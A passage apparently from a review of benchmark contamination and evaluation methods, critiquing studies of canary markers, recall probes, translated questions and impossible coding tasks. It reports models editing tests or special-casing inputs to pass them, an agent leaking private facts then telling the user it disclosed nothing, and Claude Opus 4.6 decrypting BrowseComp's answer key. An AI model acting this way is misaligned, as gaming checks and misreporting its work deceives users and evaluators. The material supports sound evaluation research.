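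As a control, they ran the same prompts on models never trained on the secrets. None of the 65,536 outputs contained a secret, as expected for strings this long.

They also found that some leaks depended on how the computer ran the model. Processing the prompts one at a time instead of in groups of eight changed the result in 342 of the 2,658 cases where the model leaked a secret under at least one method. One pairing went from leaking to not leaking. Repeating the one-at-a-time run exactly gave identical outputs, so an evaluator who wants others to reproduce a match should record these settings along with the prompt.

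These secrets were in the models' training data, not in a hidden file, but the lesson about coverage also applies to live tests, because an agent that does not find the answer key in one run of a task may find it in another.

### Secrets that show without being repeated

A model can reveal a secret without repeating any part of it. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave a model a secret word and asked it to write a short story without mentioning or hinting at the word. They used 15 words, including "violin", "patience" and "invoice". No story contained its secret word, so an exact search for it would have found nothing.

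They then showed a judge, usually the same model in a separate conversation, two stories written with different secret words and asked which story was written with a given word. Guessing would be right half the time. They showed every pair in both orders because some judges tended to pick whichever story came first.

| Model | Judge picked the right story | Judge named the exact word, out of 30 trials |
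|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.3% | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1% | 14 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6% | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5% | 8 |
| Grok 4 | 63.9% | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6% | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9% | 1 |

In the trials that asked for the exact word, the judge had up to 20 guesses per story. Some stories made the word easy to guess. When its word was "lighthouse", Opus wrote about an old man climbing a spiral staircase to polish a great lens, and the judge named the word at once.

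The results for Gemini and GPT-5.4 are below 50%, which Holtzman and West interpret as a reversed signal, meaning that the secret still shaped the story but pushed it away from the word. The evidence is clearer in another experiment, where they told the models to avoid every theme connected with the secret. Accuracy fell to between 8.8% and 30.3% for six of the seven models, and to 47.5% for DeepSeek. Accuracy of 10% is as informative as accuracy of 90%. An evaluator who plans to count low scores as evidence should decide this beforehand and use a two-sided test.

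Holtzman and West overstate the statistical certainty of these figures. Their test treats the 420 comparisons per model as independent, but 15 stories make only 105 pairs, and each pair appears four times. One unusually revealing story can therefore affect many comparisons. The small departures from 50% for Gemini and GPT-5.4 are the most doubtful. The larger effects are more convincing because they appeared in several models and, more weakly, with 15 words sampled at random from a list of common nouns.

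Leakage depended on how much freedom the task allowed. Accuracy for short jokes was between 46% and 55%, partly because models told the same joke whatever the secret word was. Opus used one joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secret words. In five-paragraph essays, only Llama clearly leaked. A benchmark that asks for a number or a short piece of code gives a model even less opportunity to hint at a secret than an essay does.

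A random salt cannot reveal this kind of leak, because a string of hexadecimal digits has no meaning that could influence a story. To test whether the meaning of hidden material affects the output, an evaluator has to hide something meaningful and choose it at random. For example, the plumbing team could toss a coin before each run to decide whether a hidden file is about violins or lighthouses, then ask a judge to guess the topic from the agent's writing. If the file has no influence, the judge will be right half the time, whatever its biases. One correct guess would prove nothing, but 16 or more in 20 runs would happen by chance only about 0.6% of the time.

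A model can also reveal a secret through its choices. *AgentTell* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that browse the web for a user who has told them not to reveal personal details to any website. The agent read a private fact on one site, such as the user's trade union membership, and then did a task on another, such as signing up for an event. The second site offered registration through the union, through other organisations, or through a general option that revealed nothing.

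The researchers called these sessions "loaded" and compared them with "cold" sessions, in which the agent went straight to the second site. Agents chose the general option in 87.2% of the cold sessions and 31.2% of the loaded ones. They chose the option that matched the secret in 61.1% of the 7,630 loaded sessions.

The researchers rotated the secret to rule out a preference for one option. Agents picked a given option 61.1% of the time when it matched the secret they held, and 1.2% of the time when they held a different one. This check works like Schwarzschild and colleagues' replacement codes, because the agent's choice changes with the secret. They also shuffled the options on the page. An agent that always clicked in the same place would have matched the secret in about 17.9% of sessions.

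Choosing a relevant option arguably differs from telling a website something. That distinction affects whether the agent broke the user's instruction, but it doesn't affect detection, because the website logs the choice either way. The agents' own reports were unreliable. In 34.5% of the sessions with a leak, the agent told the user it had disclosed no personal or account information.

The plumbing team can look for the same behaviour by adding eight unanswerable questions with ten options each and drawing new random answers for the hidden key before every run. An agent that has read the key may choose those answers without quoting the file. An agent that has not read it would have a 7.3 in ten million chance of matching at least seven, the same as a clean model with DyePack's eight triggers.

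### Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp

A salt marks only the copy of the test that the evaluator controls, but an agent with web access may find another copy. This happened when Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a benchmark of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. The benchmark's makers published the answers in encrypted form, with its canary string as the key. Jacovi and colleagues had recommended publishing a password next to an encrypted test because crawlers would not use it, but an agent that can search the web and run programs could.

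Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model originally gave a score of 86.81% for a set-up in which one agent assigns research to several others. On 6 March 2026, Anthropic reported that an improved detector had flagged 11 questions that the model had solved in unintended ways. Anthropic blocked the sources of the leaks and reran those questions. The model still answered eight correctly, and losing the other three lowered its score by 0.24 points to 86.57%.

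According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test*, the model reached the protected answers on two of the 1,266 questions. In both cases it had searched for a long time without success, suspected that the question came from a benchmark and worked out which one. It then confirmed one answer with an ordinary web search and submitted the other directly.

If both cases are among the 11 that Anthropic flagged, the other nine were probably ordinary web leaks, in which the model came across a page that revealed the answer. This is an inference from Anthropic's fix, which was to block sources, and not from a published description of each case.

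The Decoder reports 16 other tasks on which the model tried and failed to get the protected answers. These attempts would not have shown up in the submitted answers, so an evaluator could find them only by reading the model's reasoning and tool records. Anthropic did not class the behaviour as a safety failure, because it had not told the model to limit its search.

A fresh salt could not have caught any of this, since the copies on the web did not contain one. The benchmark's fixed canary might have helped, because an agent that uses the string as a key is likely to leave it in its tool records, where an exact search would find it. A person would still have to examine each match, because an agent could also come across the canary on a page about the benchmark.

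Without such a marker, detectors can miss leaked answers. When Anthropic tested the same model with web access on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions, it blocked known sources of answers and had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, review every transcript. Staff then checked the transcripts Sonnet flagged. An improved detector later found three more cases, and the score fell from 53.1% to 53.0%.

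## Asking a model to recall test items, and what the markers miss

In a recall probe, an evaluator asks a model to complete or reconstruct a test item that has no planted marker. The method works on tests that are already public and requires only the model's replies.

The simplest version is to give the model the beginning of an item and ask for the rest. For the tank question, the prompt might stop after "A tank holds 340 litres and drains". A model that hasn't seen the question could continue in many sensible ways, so one that continues with 8 litres a minute, 100 litres remaining and the answer 30 has probably seen it.

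In *The Illusion of Reasoning*, Lan, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested recall in Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a maths model from Alibaba. Its developers have confirmed that they trained it on the training portions of MATH and of GSM8K, a set of school word problems. The researchers gave the model the first 40% of each question and sampled 16 continuations. At least one continuation reached the right answer for 39.8% of the GSM8K questions and 38.6% of the MATH questions.

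Another version hides an answer option. Suppose the tank question offers 30, 42.5, 55 and 12.5 minutes. The evaluator hides 12.5, tells the model that 30 is correct and asks for the missing option. A model could calculate the correct answer, but the question's writer chose the wrong options arbitrarily, so a model that supplies 12.5 may have seen the test.

In this case the evidence would be weak, because the model could guess the option. Dividing 340 by 8 gives 42.5, the time to empty the whole tank, and adding the 100 litres instead of subtracting them gives 55. A model that notices these mistakes could try another common one, dividing 100 by 8, to get 12.5. If the hidden option were 37.2, which doesn't result from any obvious mistake, restoring it would be much stronger evidence. Recalling a long passage exactly is stronger evidence still, which is why GPT-4-base's recall of BIG-bench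 code was convincing.

### Memory or inference?

Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, applied two recall probes to 513 MMLU questions, nine from each of the benchmark's 57 subjects. One probe hid a wrong option, and the other blanked the longest substantial word in the question. They flagged a question if the model's guess shared at least half of the hidden option's tokens, or if the model restored the blanked word exactly.

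| Model | Questions flagged | Option at least half matched | Option restored exactly | Word restored exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76.6% | 76.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 76.4% | 43.5% | 19.9% | 60.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 73.7% | 42.7% | 21.4% | 57.8% |
| GPT-4o | 72.9% | 37.6% | 15.6% | 62.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 69.6% | 37.0% | 13.1% | 54.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.1% | 37.6% | 15.0% | 50.0% |
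| Average | 72.5% | 45.8% | 14.2% | 47.4% |

Reddy M and Karmakar conclude from the 72.5% average that the models have memorised the vast majority of the questions. The probes can't support that conclusion, because a clean model could pass many of them. In the tank question, the longest word is "minutes", and anyone who has just read "8 litres a minute" can fill the gap in "After how many ___ do 100 litres remain?" They compare the models with a baseline of about 0.002%, the chance of picking the word at random from a vocabulary. But language models predict words from context, so a clean model would score far above that.

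The half-match rule is also lenient. If the hidden option is "12.5 minutes" and the model answers "20 minutes", it has matched one of the two words. Even an exact match can come from inference rather than recall. Some MMLU questions ask whether each of two statements is true and offer the four possible combinations, so a model can work out the hidden option from the three visible ones.

The probes lack a control set of similar questions that the models cannot have seen, so their false positive rate is unknown. In a separate web search, Reddy M and Karmakar found substantial parts of a question's wording together with its correct answer for only 13.8% of the questions. They interpret the gap between that figure and the much higher rates from the probes as memorisation that a web search cannot detect, but correct guesses could explain much of it.

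DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, matched at least half of the hidden option on 76.6% of questions, the highest rate of any model, but never restored an option or a word exactly. Reddy M and Karmakar call this "distributed memorization", meaning that the model stored the content of the questions without their exact wording.

R1's zero for blanked words makes this hard to believe. The other five models restored at least half of those words, and a capable model should have got some right without remembering the test, since a word like "minutes" can be guessed. A scoring fault is more likely. R1 writes out long reasoning before it answers. If the scoring program compared that whole text with the hidden option, it would never find an exact match but would find many of the option's words. In another experiment in the same paper, R1 answered only 29.2% of ordinary four-option MMLU questions correctly,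 barely better than guessing, while DeepSeek-V3 got 67.7%. This also suggests a scoring fault, but confirming it would require the raw replies.

Partial reconstruction alone cannot show whether a model memorised a test item or inferred the missing parts. An evaluator could run the same probe on newly written questions of the same kind and count only how far the success rate on the old questions exceeds the rate on the new ones. Zhang and colleagues' work on membership inference implies that even this would not give a strict false positive rate for the old questions, but it would be far better than comparing the models with random guessing.

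### Reworded questions

A recall probe still works if a developer has stripped the canary string from a test file, but it depends on the exact wording of the questions. When Lan and colleagues reworded the questions and kept the numbers, the share that the Qwen model could answer from the first 40% of each question fell from 39.8% to 17.6% on GSM8K and from 38.6% to 19.1% on MATH. The model had trained on the original wording. A developer who wants to hide exposure would instead train on reworded questions, but the mismatch with the probe would be similar.

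Lan and colleagues' alternative is the Zero-CoT Probe. CoT stands for chain of thought, the working that a model writes out before its answer. They reasoned that a model which has trained on a question may have learned to go straight from its meaning to the answer, even if the wording has changed. Normally this is impossible to see, because a capable model can work out the answer anyway. The probe therefore makes the model answer without any working:

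1. For each test question, write a reference version with a different story and different numbers of similar size, but the same steps. The tank question might become one about a barrel that holds 410 litres and drains at 9 litres a minute, with 50 litres to remain and 40 as the answer.
2. Make the model answer both versions immediately. With an open model, the evaluator starts the reply with "The final answer is" so that the model can only fill in the answer. With a closed model, the evaluator has to ask for the answer alone.
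3. Compare accuracy on the two versions. A model that is simply good at mental arithmetic should do equally well on both.

Without showing its working, the Qwen model correctly answered 49.3% of the original MATH questions, 43.1% of the reworded ones and 31.3% of the reference versions. DeepSeek-Math, whose developers had also trained it on these questions, scored 37.3%, 30.0% and 20.4%. On GSM1K, a set similar to GSM8K that appeared after both models were trained, the Qwen model scored 23.3% on the originals and 22.2% on the reference versions, while DeepSeek-Math did slightly worse on the originals than on the reference versions.

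Lan and colleagues also trained the Qwen model on six reworded versions of each question in half of Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems. On 1,000 of those questions in their original wording, it scored 26.7% without writing out its working, against 16.7% on the reference versions. There was no significant gap on the held-back half. That comparison tests whether the new numbers in the reference versions made the mental arithmetic harder, which human raters may miss when they judge two questions equally difficult.

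The paper reports its results as a "Contamination Confidence" score. For a p-value below about 0.37,

B = 1 / (−e × p × ln p), score = B / (B + 1)

A p-value of 0.01 gives a score of 0.89. According to the paper's appendix, this is an upper limit on the probability that the model trained on the test, assuming a prior probability of 50%. If only 5% of the models under test had trained on it, the same p-value would give an upper limit of about 30%.

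Lan and colleagues' score rises with the number of questions tested, so it measures the strength of the evidence and not the amount of exposure. Their model trained on reworded Omni-MATH questions had a gap of ten percentage points whether they tested it on 50, 100 or 1,000 questions, but the score was 0.578, 0.794 and 1.000 respectively. These results contradict their presentation of the score as also a measure of how severe the contamination is.

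Lan and colleagues' method for building the reference versions requires questions that contain numbers, and the probe works only if the model skips its reasoning. GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 complied at least 92% of the time when asked for the answer alone, but Lan and colleagues expect such instructions to become less effective as developers optimise models for step-by-step reasoning. The probe flagged GPT-4o on both GSM8K and MATH-500, a selection of MATH problems, but did not flag GPT-5.1 on either. Lan and colleagues decline to draw conclusions about GPT-5.1's training data from this result.

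### Translated questions

Translating a question changes its wording but keeps its answer. In *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026) fine-tuned four small open models on English training questions plus Arabic translations of 0%, 10%, 50% or 100% of the MMLU test. They then gave the models the test in English.

| Model | Score with no Arabic test items | Score with all of them |
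|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 57.7% | 69.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 33.2% | 43.1% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 22.0% | 28.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 55.3% | 58.1% |

Some of this gain may come from practice with multiple-choice questions, since the models that saw more of the test also trained on more of them. A fairer control would have added the same number of Arabic questions from outside the test. Gemma started below the 25% expected from guessing, so part of its gain could come from learning to answer in the required format.

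The researchers then used a recall probe in English. They shuffled the options, hid a wrong one and checked whether the model gave the position of an option before the shuffle. Random guessing would match that position 25% of the time. Llama matched it 64.5% of the time after training on half of the translations, a clear sign of exposure, but only 45.6% after training on all of them. Qwen never rose more than 0.6 points above 25%. Mistral gained the most on the test but stayed near zero on the probe.

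They also tried Min-K%++, a membership inference method that looks for unusually confident token probabilities. They measured it by AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random training item higher than a random item from outside the training data. Guessing gives 50%, and Min-K%++ scored between 33% and 44% on MMLU.

The results were less consistent on XQuAD, where a model answers questions about a passage it can read. Gemma and Llama improved with exposure, but Mistral's score fell sharply after full exposure. Seeing the questions beforehand matters less when the passage already contains the answer.

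Abbas and colleagues suggest asking each question in English, Arabic and French and counting how often the model gives the same answer in all three. Qwen's agreement rate rose from 9.0% with no exposure to 79.9% with exposure to half of the translations. Mistral's changed only modestly, although its score rose by 11 points. Agreement can also come from knowledge, since an unexposed model that gets 90% of the questions right in each language will give the same answer in all three on at least 70% of them. The method is therefore most useful to someone who can compare the model with an unexposed copy, which outsiders almost never have. Abbas and colleagues call it a diagnostic, not a test of whether the items were in the training data.

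### Further training after exposure

Developers now train most reasoning models in two stages. The model first learns to imitate worked solutions, which is called supervised fine-tuning. Then, in reinforcement learning, it writes its own solutions, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful ones more likely. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) examined whether exposure to test items in the first stage is still detectable after the second.

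They added half the questions from each of six maths and science benchmarks to the fine-tuning data of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with solutions written by a stronger model, and held back the other half. They then trained the model with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, on questions from outside the benchmarks. The table shows the average score on the six benchmarks and the AUROC of a simple detector based on the model's loss.

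| Training | Average score | AUROC of the loss detector |
|---|---|---|
| Clean fine-tuning | 38.4% | – |
| Fine-tuning with test questions | 47.2% | 75.5% |
| Clean fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 40.5% | – |
| Fine-tuning with test questions, then reinforcement learning | 45.6% | 61.3% |

Reinforcement learning removed more than half of the detector's advantage over guessing but left much of the inflated score. The paper reports 7.1 points of remaining inflation, but that figure compares a model after reinforcement learning with a clean model before reinforcement learning. The difference between the two models that had both stages is 5.0 points. The best of the ten detectors, which assumes access to data like the model's training data, fell from 89.1% to 80.1%.

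Wang and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, a part of GRPO that stops a solution from influencing the next update if its probability has moved too far from what it was when the model wrote it. They argue that clipping affects unseen questions more, because the model's correct solutions to them vary more, and that it brings the losses on seen and unseen questions closer together. Their mathematical argument assumes that the reinforcement learning uses the benchmark questions themselves, which it did not in the main experiment. More direct evidence comes from an experiment in which GRPO without clipping lowered the loss detector's AUROC by 2.2 points, compared with 14.2 points with clipping.

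Hiding exposure was even easier in models that could already reason well. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned four such models on half of the test questions as a last step. The average score of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B rose from 48.4% to 60.1%, and a 14-billion-parameter model rose from 59.8% to 69.2%. No detector averaged more than 66% AUROC on any of the four models, and a verbatim-completion probe scored between 50% and 57%. The training raised the models' confidence about as much on unseen questions as on seen ones, apparently because they had learned something general about such problems. This left little of the difference between seen and unseen questions that the detectors look for.

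These detectors test one question at a time, but a test that pools thousands of questions could find a difference too small to show in any one of them. None of the ten detectors uses a planted marker, so the experiment does not show whether reinforcement learning would also hide a random string from a rank test. The Zero-CoT Probe detected exposure in models that had gone through both stages, but Lan and colleagues did not test whether long reinforcement learning on unrelated questions would hide it.

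A negative result from a recall probe or one of these detectors does not prove that a model has not seen the test. The model may have seen it in another wording or language, or its developer may have trained it further after that. Before relying on a negative result, an evaluator would need evidence that the method detects that kind of exposure in a similar model.

### How much does exposure raise a score?

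A positive result also doesn't show how much a score is inflated. The Zero-CoT Probe gave the Qwen model 1.000 on GSM8K, the highest possible score. But when the model could write out its working as usual, it got 95.8% of the exposed questions right and 96.2% of the reference versions, which had new numbers. The model had clearly been exposed to the original questions, but this had not raised its score on them above its score on the reference versions.

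Some published estimates of score inflation do not measure a change in score. Reddy M and Karmakar estimate that exposure raised accuracy on MMLU's science and maths questions by 5.4 points, which they calculated by multiplying the reported accuracy (0.74) by the share of questions that their web search flagged (0.181) and a constant of 0.4. The result would have been the same if the models had learned nothing from the exposed questions.

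Measuring the effect requires comparing a model that saw a question with an otherwise similar model that did not. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) makes this comparison with 2,048 new programming tasks. Each task gives a short program with one value missing, such as the threshold in "keep the records whose value is at least ___", and four options for filling it in. A private list determines which option is correct. Nothing in the task reveals the answer, so a model that has not seen the list can only guess.

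Half of the tasks were in SQL, a language for querying databases, and half in Python. Singh divided the tasks in each language into two halves, then trained a separate pair of adapters for each combination of base model and language, eight adapters in all. An adapter is a small set of added weights that training adjusts while the original model stays fixed. Adapter A learned the answers for the first half of the tasks and adapter B those for the second. Both also trained on the same unrelated material. For each task, the effect of exposure is

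accuracy of the adapter that saw the answer − accuracy of the adapter that did not

and the estimate for each model and language is the average over all tasks in that language. The difficulty of a task cancels out because the same task appears on both sides. If adapter A happened to be better overall, that would raise the difference on its own half and lower it by the same amount on the other half.

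Singh also repeated the test with reworded tasks and with tasks whose tables and data fields were renamed. The gains are in percentage points.

| Model and task type | Not exposed | Exposed | Gain (95% interval) | Gain when reworded | Gain with new names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SQL | 24.8% | 28.1% | 3.2 (2.8 to 3.7) | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.7% | 31.9% | 7.2 (5.7 to 8.7) | 7.5 | 2.8 |
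| Gemma 4 31B, SQL | 25.0% | 35.7% | 10.7 (9.9 to 11.5) | 10.3 | 5.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 25.0% | 29.2% | 4.3 (3.0 to 5.6) | 4.1 | 4.5 |

This is good evidence that exposure caused the gains and that they survive rewording. The size of the gains is much less informative because it depends on the set-up. Each answer appeared 64 times in training, in two formats. Singh ran the adapters at 28% to 44% of full strength and sampled one model's answers at a high temperature, which makes them more random. Stronger adapters or less random answers would probably have produced larger gains.

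The intervals reflect differences between tasks, but they leave out variation between training runs because Singh trained only one adapter for each half of the benchmark. All the tasks in a half share an adapter, so learning one answer may help or hinder learning another. The estimate therefore applies to exposure to half a benchmark at once during fine-tuning, not to a single question seen in pretraining.

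The gains do not carry over directly to an ordinary benchmark, where a clean model can solve many of the questions. Suppose a model recalls a fraction r of the answers and guesses the rest. With four options, its expected accuracy is

0.25 + 0.75r

For Gemma's 35.7% on the SQL tasks, r is about 0.14. If a clean model gets 80% of a benchmark right, recall can help only with the 20% it would otherwise miss. Assuming recall is equally likely on easy and hard questions, the same r would then add 2.8 points instead of 10.7. With a clean score of 97%, it would add about 0.4 points. An evaluator who detects exposure in a finished model usually knows neither r nor the clean score.

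## Tasks that no honest solver can pass

To measure how much exposure has raised a score, an evaluator has to know what a clean model would have scored. An impossible task is one altered so that no solution that follows its instructions can pass its checks. The evaluator therefore knows in advance that an honest solver will score zero, and that any pass must come from something other than following the instructions.

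In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) made such tasks from two coding benchmarks by changing the tests to contradict the written specification. They told the model to follow the specification and counted every pass as a violation. The model could open the tests, so a pass shows how it behaves when passing requires ignoring its instructions, not whether the tests had leaked. This behaviour is hard to see on an ordinary task, because code written only to satisfy the tests gets the same pass mark as a real solution.

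### Two ways to contradict a specification

A unit test runs a piece of code on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected value. Each comparison is called an assertion. Suppose the plumbing team asks for a function called "minutes", which takes a tank's starting volume, its drain rate and a target volume. The specification says to subtract the target from the starting volume and divide by the rate. The original test contains this assertion:

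minutes(340, 8, 100) == 30

The first alteration, which Zhong and colleagues call "one-off", changes one expected value:

minutes(340, 8, 100) == 31

A function that follows the specification returns 30 and fails. The other alteration, "conflicting", keeps the original assertion and adds one that contradicts it:

minutes(340, 8, 100) == 30
minutes(340, 8, 100) == 31

No function that gives the same output for the same input can pass both, whatever the specification says.

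Models that passed such tasks used four main methods. They edited the tests, wrote code that treated the tested input as a special case, made the result depend on earlier calls, or changed how the program decides whether two values are equal. Claude models and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests. OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 used all four methods on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks.

Zhong and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 write both altered versions of 103 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, and of 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. For SWE-bench, they checked that each altered test rejected both the project's real fix and the unchanged code. This removed 8.8% of the one-off alterations and 3.4% of the conflicting ones. They could not run the same check on LiveCodeBench because it has no standard solutions.

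### Pass rates

*ImpossibleBench* tested eight models from 2025. On SWE-bench, GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. The paper's overview chart also gives 70% for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 54% for Claude Opus 4.1, 48% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 39% for o3. The chart is not labelled with the version of the tasks, but its figure for GPT-5 is the one-off rate. On the conflicting tasks, Opus 4.1 passed 50% and o3 49%, and the average for all eight models was 38%.

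Passes were much rarer on LiveCodeBench, where the models wrote a single function without tools. GPT-5 passed three of the 103 one-off tasks there (2.9%).

The score depends on a model's ability as well as its tendency to cheat, so Zhong and colleagues overstate the case when they call it a "noiseless proxy" for that tendency. An altered SWE-bench task keeps its other tests, so a model that games the impossible assertion but fails another test does not pass. In their study, more capable models generally passed more impossible tasks, and models passed more often when the original task was easy. One would expect both results if weaker models sometimes try to game the tests and fail. But ability does not fully explain the scores, since Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 are more capable than Sonnet 3.7 and passed less often.

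### Prompts, feedback and access to the tests

The wording of the prompt had the largest effect. Zhong and colleagues compared four prompts on the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, all forbidding edits to the tests. In the loosest, they told the model to implement the specification and pass all tests. In the next, they left out the request to pass all tests. In a stricter one, they asked the model to point out flawed tests and said that a correct implementation mattered more than passing them. In the strictest, they told the model to stop if it found a flawed test, and not to shape its code to pass.

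Under the two looser prompts, GPT-5 and o3 each passed more than 85% of the tasks. Under the strictest, o3 passed 33% and GPT-5 passed 1%. The prompt had no statistically significant effect on scores on the original tasks. The pass rates in the previous section all come from strict prompts.

The table shows how changes to the set-up affected pass rates on the conflicting tasks.

| Change | Benchmark | Model | Before | After |
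|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest prompt instead of a loose one | LiveCodeBench | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Looser prompt instead of a strict one | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 54% | 66% |
| Looser prompt instead of a strict one | SWE-bench | Claude Opus 4.1 | 50% | 55% |
| Repeated submissions with feedback | SWE-bench | Average of all models | 33% | 38% |
| Option to stop and ask for a human | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
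| Option to stop and ask for a human | SWE-bench | o3 | 49% | 12% |

Models could normally submit up to ten times and learned after each attempt which tests had failed. This feedback also helped with honest work, raising the average pass rate on the unaltered SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%.

Making the tests read-only prevented models from passing by editing them. This worked well for Opus 4.1, which relied mainly on edits, but it could not stop a model from writing code tailored to the tests. Hiding the tests reduced passes to almost zero but also lowered scores on the original tasks.

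Runs with hidden tests are a useful control, because a model cannot tailor its solution to a value it has not seen. Zhong and colleagues attribute most of the few remaining passes to solutions general enough to satisfy unexpected tests. Such a pass suggests that the task was possible. An evaluator can also check for run-time leakage by replacing an expected value in a hidden test with a random one, as the plumbing team did with its answer key.

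### What a pass means

A model may pass an impossible task because it is deliberately gaming the tests or because it takes them as the true instruction. Programmers often treat tests as the more exact statement of what a project's owner wants, especially when the description is vague. The loosest prompt even requires both a faithful implementation and a pass on every test. A model cannot do both and must disobey part of the prompt, so GPT-5's 92% pass rate is poor evidence of deliberate gaming.

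The strictest prompt includes instructions for what to do when the tests conflict with the specification, so a model can no longer reasonably give the tests priority. A pass then usually means the model broke an explicit instruction, unless it failed to detect the conflict.

Some one-off tasks in SWE-bench remain ambiguous even with a strict prompt, because bug reports do not specify every detail. Suppose a report asks for a clear error message, and the alteration changes the expected text from "invalid date" to "wrong date". Code that produces "wrong date" passes without contradicting the report. Zhong and colleagues showed that the project's real fix failed the altered test, but they did not show that the report ruled out the altered value. Even some unaltered SWE-bench tests require details missing from the description, such as the "edit_only" parameter, an example from OpenAI's audit.

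Conflicting assertions should avoid this problem, but one of the paper's examples appears to be solvable. It comes from the astronomy library Astropy, where a property called "prop" tries to read a missing attribute called "random_attr". The original assertion requires the error message to match "random_attr", and the added one requires the same message to match "prop". The testing tool, pytest, only checks that each pattern appears somewhere in the message, so a message saying that "random_attr" is missing and that "prop" tried to read it would pass both assertions. It would arguably also fix the bug as reported, by identifying the attribute as missing and not the property.

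The models' written reasoning can help separate gaming from misunderstanding. In two runs, neither model had mistaken the altered test for the specification. In one, GPT-5 noticed that a test required one value to equal two different strings. It submitted a correct solution and wrote that it would not modify the tests, but after five failed attempts it changed the code so that the value counted as equal to any string. In the other, o3 recognised a contradiction, quoted the instruction to stop, and reasoned that it could neither stop nor edit the test, so it had to make the code pass.

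The experiment was also flawed because the prompt told the models to stop, but the main set-up made them continue for a fixed number of turns and kept reporting failures. When Zhong and colleagues let a model end the run by flagging the task for a human, GPT-5's pass rate fell from 54% to 9%. Most of its passes on these tasks therefore depended on having no accepted way to stop. The 9% is a better estimate of how often it games a test when it has an honest alternative. The option made much less difference to Opus 4.1.

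A pass does not show that the model tried to deceive anyone. In one published example, Sonnet 3.7 fixed the bug correctly, reversed a faulty assertion despite the ban on editing, and reported the edit in its final summary. Zhong and colleagues are therefore wrong to call their collection of passing runs "verified deceptive solutions".

Given the full record of each of these runs, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 flagged 86% to 89% of the passes on LiveCodeBench as cheating, but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench. In one run that went undetected, Opus 4.1 had justified following the altered test as "backward compatibility". The low rates on SWE-bench suggest that reading transcripts cannot replace a task with a known answer. However, some of the apparent misses may be correct judgements if the task had a legitimate solution.

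### Broken test files

An altered test may also be impossible to pass because the alteration accidentally broke the test file. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, compared the altered test files with the originals and found many such cases. Some files no longer compiled, some crashed on an undefined name, and others lacked a file that the original task adds. They removed 54 of the 348 one-off SWE-bench tasks (about 16%) and 66 of the 348 conflicting ones (about 19%). On LiveCodeBench, they removed only one of the 103 tasks in each version.

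The check by Zhong and colleagues could not catch these faults because it required the real fix and the unchanged code to fail the altered test, and any code fails if the test file does not run. A better check would also restore the original assertion and confirm that the real fix then passes.

Broken files can distort the pass rate in either direction. If a file cannot run, a model that leaves it alone fails the task, even if it would have gamed a working test. This makes the pass rate too low. But a model that can edit the tests might repair the file and pass, and the benchmark would count the repair as a violation. Let p be the reported pass rate, N the number of tasks and b the number of broken ones. The rate on the working tasks then lies between

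(pN − b) / (N − b) and pN / (N − b)

If GPT-5's results came from the same files, its score of 76% on the one-off tasks could correspond to anything from 72% to 90% on the working ones, and its 54% on the conflicting tasks to anything from 43% to 67%. The lower limits apply if the model passed every broken task, and the upper limits if it passed none. The true values are probably nearer the upper limits, since a model would have to repair a broken file before it could pass. The faults also complicate comparisons between models, because a model that readily edits tests is more likely to pass broken tasks.

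After removing the broken tasks, Khursheed and colleagues used the benchmark to study the effect of training OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b by reinforcement learning on coding tasks that it could pass by cheating. The model's pass rate on the impossible LiveCodeBench tasks rose from 3% to 38%, even though the prompt included an instruction to flag flawed tests.

The researchers also trained two versions of the model that had first learned written rules, including a rule against gaming evaluations. After the same reinforcement learning, these versions passed 52% and 13% of the impossible LiveCodeBench tasks. After training on ordinary bug fixes, with the original tests restored before grading, they passed 0.5% and 6.4%. This is good evidence that the pass rate reflects what training rewarded and not just practice at coding, although the researchers ran the bug-fix training only once per version.

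### Shortcuts that an agent can ignore

A model can pass an impossible task only by breaking the rules. Evaluators may also want to know what it does when it could succeed honestly. In *BaitBench*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) tested this by planting an optional shortcut in small machine-learning tasks.

In each task, an agent gets a table of training data and a public test set, and has to write a program that predicts a value for each row. The agent can score its program on the public set as often as it likes. The researchers keep a second test set hidden, in which the shortcut does not work. A program that has learned a real pattern should do about equally well on both sets, while one that relies on the shortcut does much worse on the hidden set.

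There are three types of task. In the first, rows from the same source, such as one customer, appear in both the training data and the public test set, so a program can partly look up the answer instead of predicting it. In the second, rows in the public test set have near-copies in the training data. The first two types contain a real pattern that an honest program can learn. In the third, every answer is an independent coin flip, so an honest program can exceed 50% accuracy only by luck.

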